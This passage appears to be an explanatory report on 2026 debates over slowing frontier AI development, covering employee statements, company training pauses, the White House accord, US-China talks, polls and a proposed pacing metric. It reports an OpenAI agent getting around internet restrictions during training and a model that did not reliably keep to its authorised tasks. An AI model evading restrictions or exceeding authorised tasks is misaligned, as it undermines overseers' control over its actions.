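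Signers reply that they are asking for preparation because the evidence is incomplete, and that nobody can build the tools for a slowdown once an emergency has begun. This is a good argument for measures such as reporting, isolated tests and research on how to verify an agreement, which would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. It does not justify a long prohibition, which could delay medical treatments and other benefits for years.

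The objection that governments take most seriously is that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might overtake them and use the lead for military purposes. Most signers accept this, so they ask for an international agreement. Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to start one. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted America to keep its lead until other countries were bound by the same rules. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed out that China had shown a wish to cooperate on safety.

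Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, suggested the ozone treaty as a model for an international agreement. But the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which an AI company that slows down does not. Missile treaties may be a closer comparison, since both sides gave up something they wanted. Știrile ProTV's *Nu știm ce urmează, învață singură* quotes a June article in which Anthropic used a missile treaty as a comparison, but warned that inspections for such treaties took decades to build and that there was not that much time.

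Some signers are also troubled by the charge that they keep building what they warn about. Newport wrote that Anthropic's employees were claiming to build something like a weapon of mass destruction that they probably could not keep from setting off by accident, and that they had no interest in stopping. Swante Scholz of Google admitted in his comment on the July statement that he worried his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. The usual reply, given by Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, is that nobody can slow down unless everybody does.

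That reply is too broad. One company cannot slow the whole industry, but it can isolate its tests, stop a risky training run or delay a product. Within weeks of the July statement, OpenAI and Anthropic were doing some of these things. An employee who stays may also prevent accidents that a replacement would not. But the same reasoning would justify staying in almost any laboratory, so anyone who relies on it should have some idea of what would make them leave.

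### Pauses, a voluntary accord and few laws

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, and the company stopped all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. These were real setbacks for a company under great commercial pressure. But each pause followed a particular failure, and neither company gave up automating its research.

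President Trump rejected a general slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

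His administration had been stricter about particular products. According to Nolan, over the summer it used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Holding back finished systems does little about the risk the July signers feared most, because a company can use a powerful unreleased model to build its successor.

Members of Congress from both parties called for action after Coxon resigned. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were already writing a bill on catastrophic risks, and six members of the House had proposed compulsory security audits in July. Neither proposal is known to have become law. On 9 September California enacted the first state rules for the independent auditors who evaluate AI products. The researchers' warnings and the break-ins both helped put pressure on lawmakers, and it is hard to separate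 their effects.

The American and Chinese governments came closer to what the July signers wanted. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Beijing described the talks simply as an AI dialogue. The Washington think-tank IFP wants the two countries to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. The dialogue is not known to have produced any agreement to pace AI.

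Opinion polls suggest the American public would accept slower AI development. A survey for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 found that 64 per cent of adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. The institute was campaigning for that position, but Gallup got a similar result the same year in a poll for a group that promotes American competitiveness, with 80 per cent wanting rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Neither survey measured how many people would change their vote over the issue, and both came before the break-ins of 2026.

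By late November OpenAI had proposed one simple tool for pacing, according to thezvi. It published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested measuring the speed of progress with the results. Outsiders could compare the figures if every company used the same text, but the figures would not measure abilities that a model gains in later training. OpenAI had also just released two new models.
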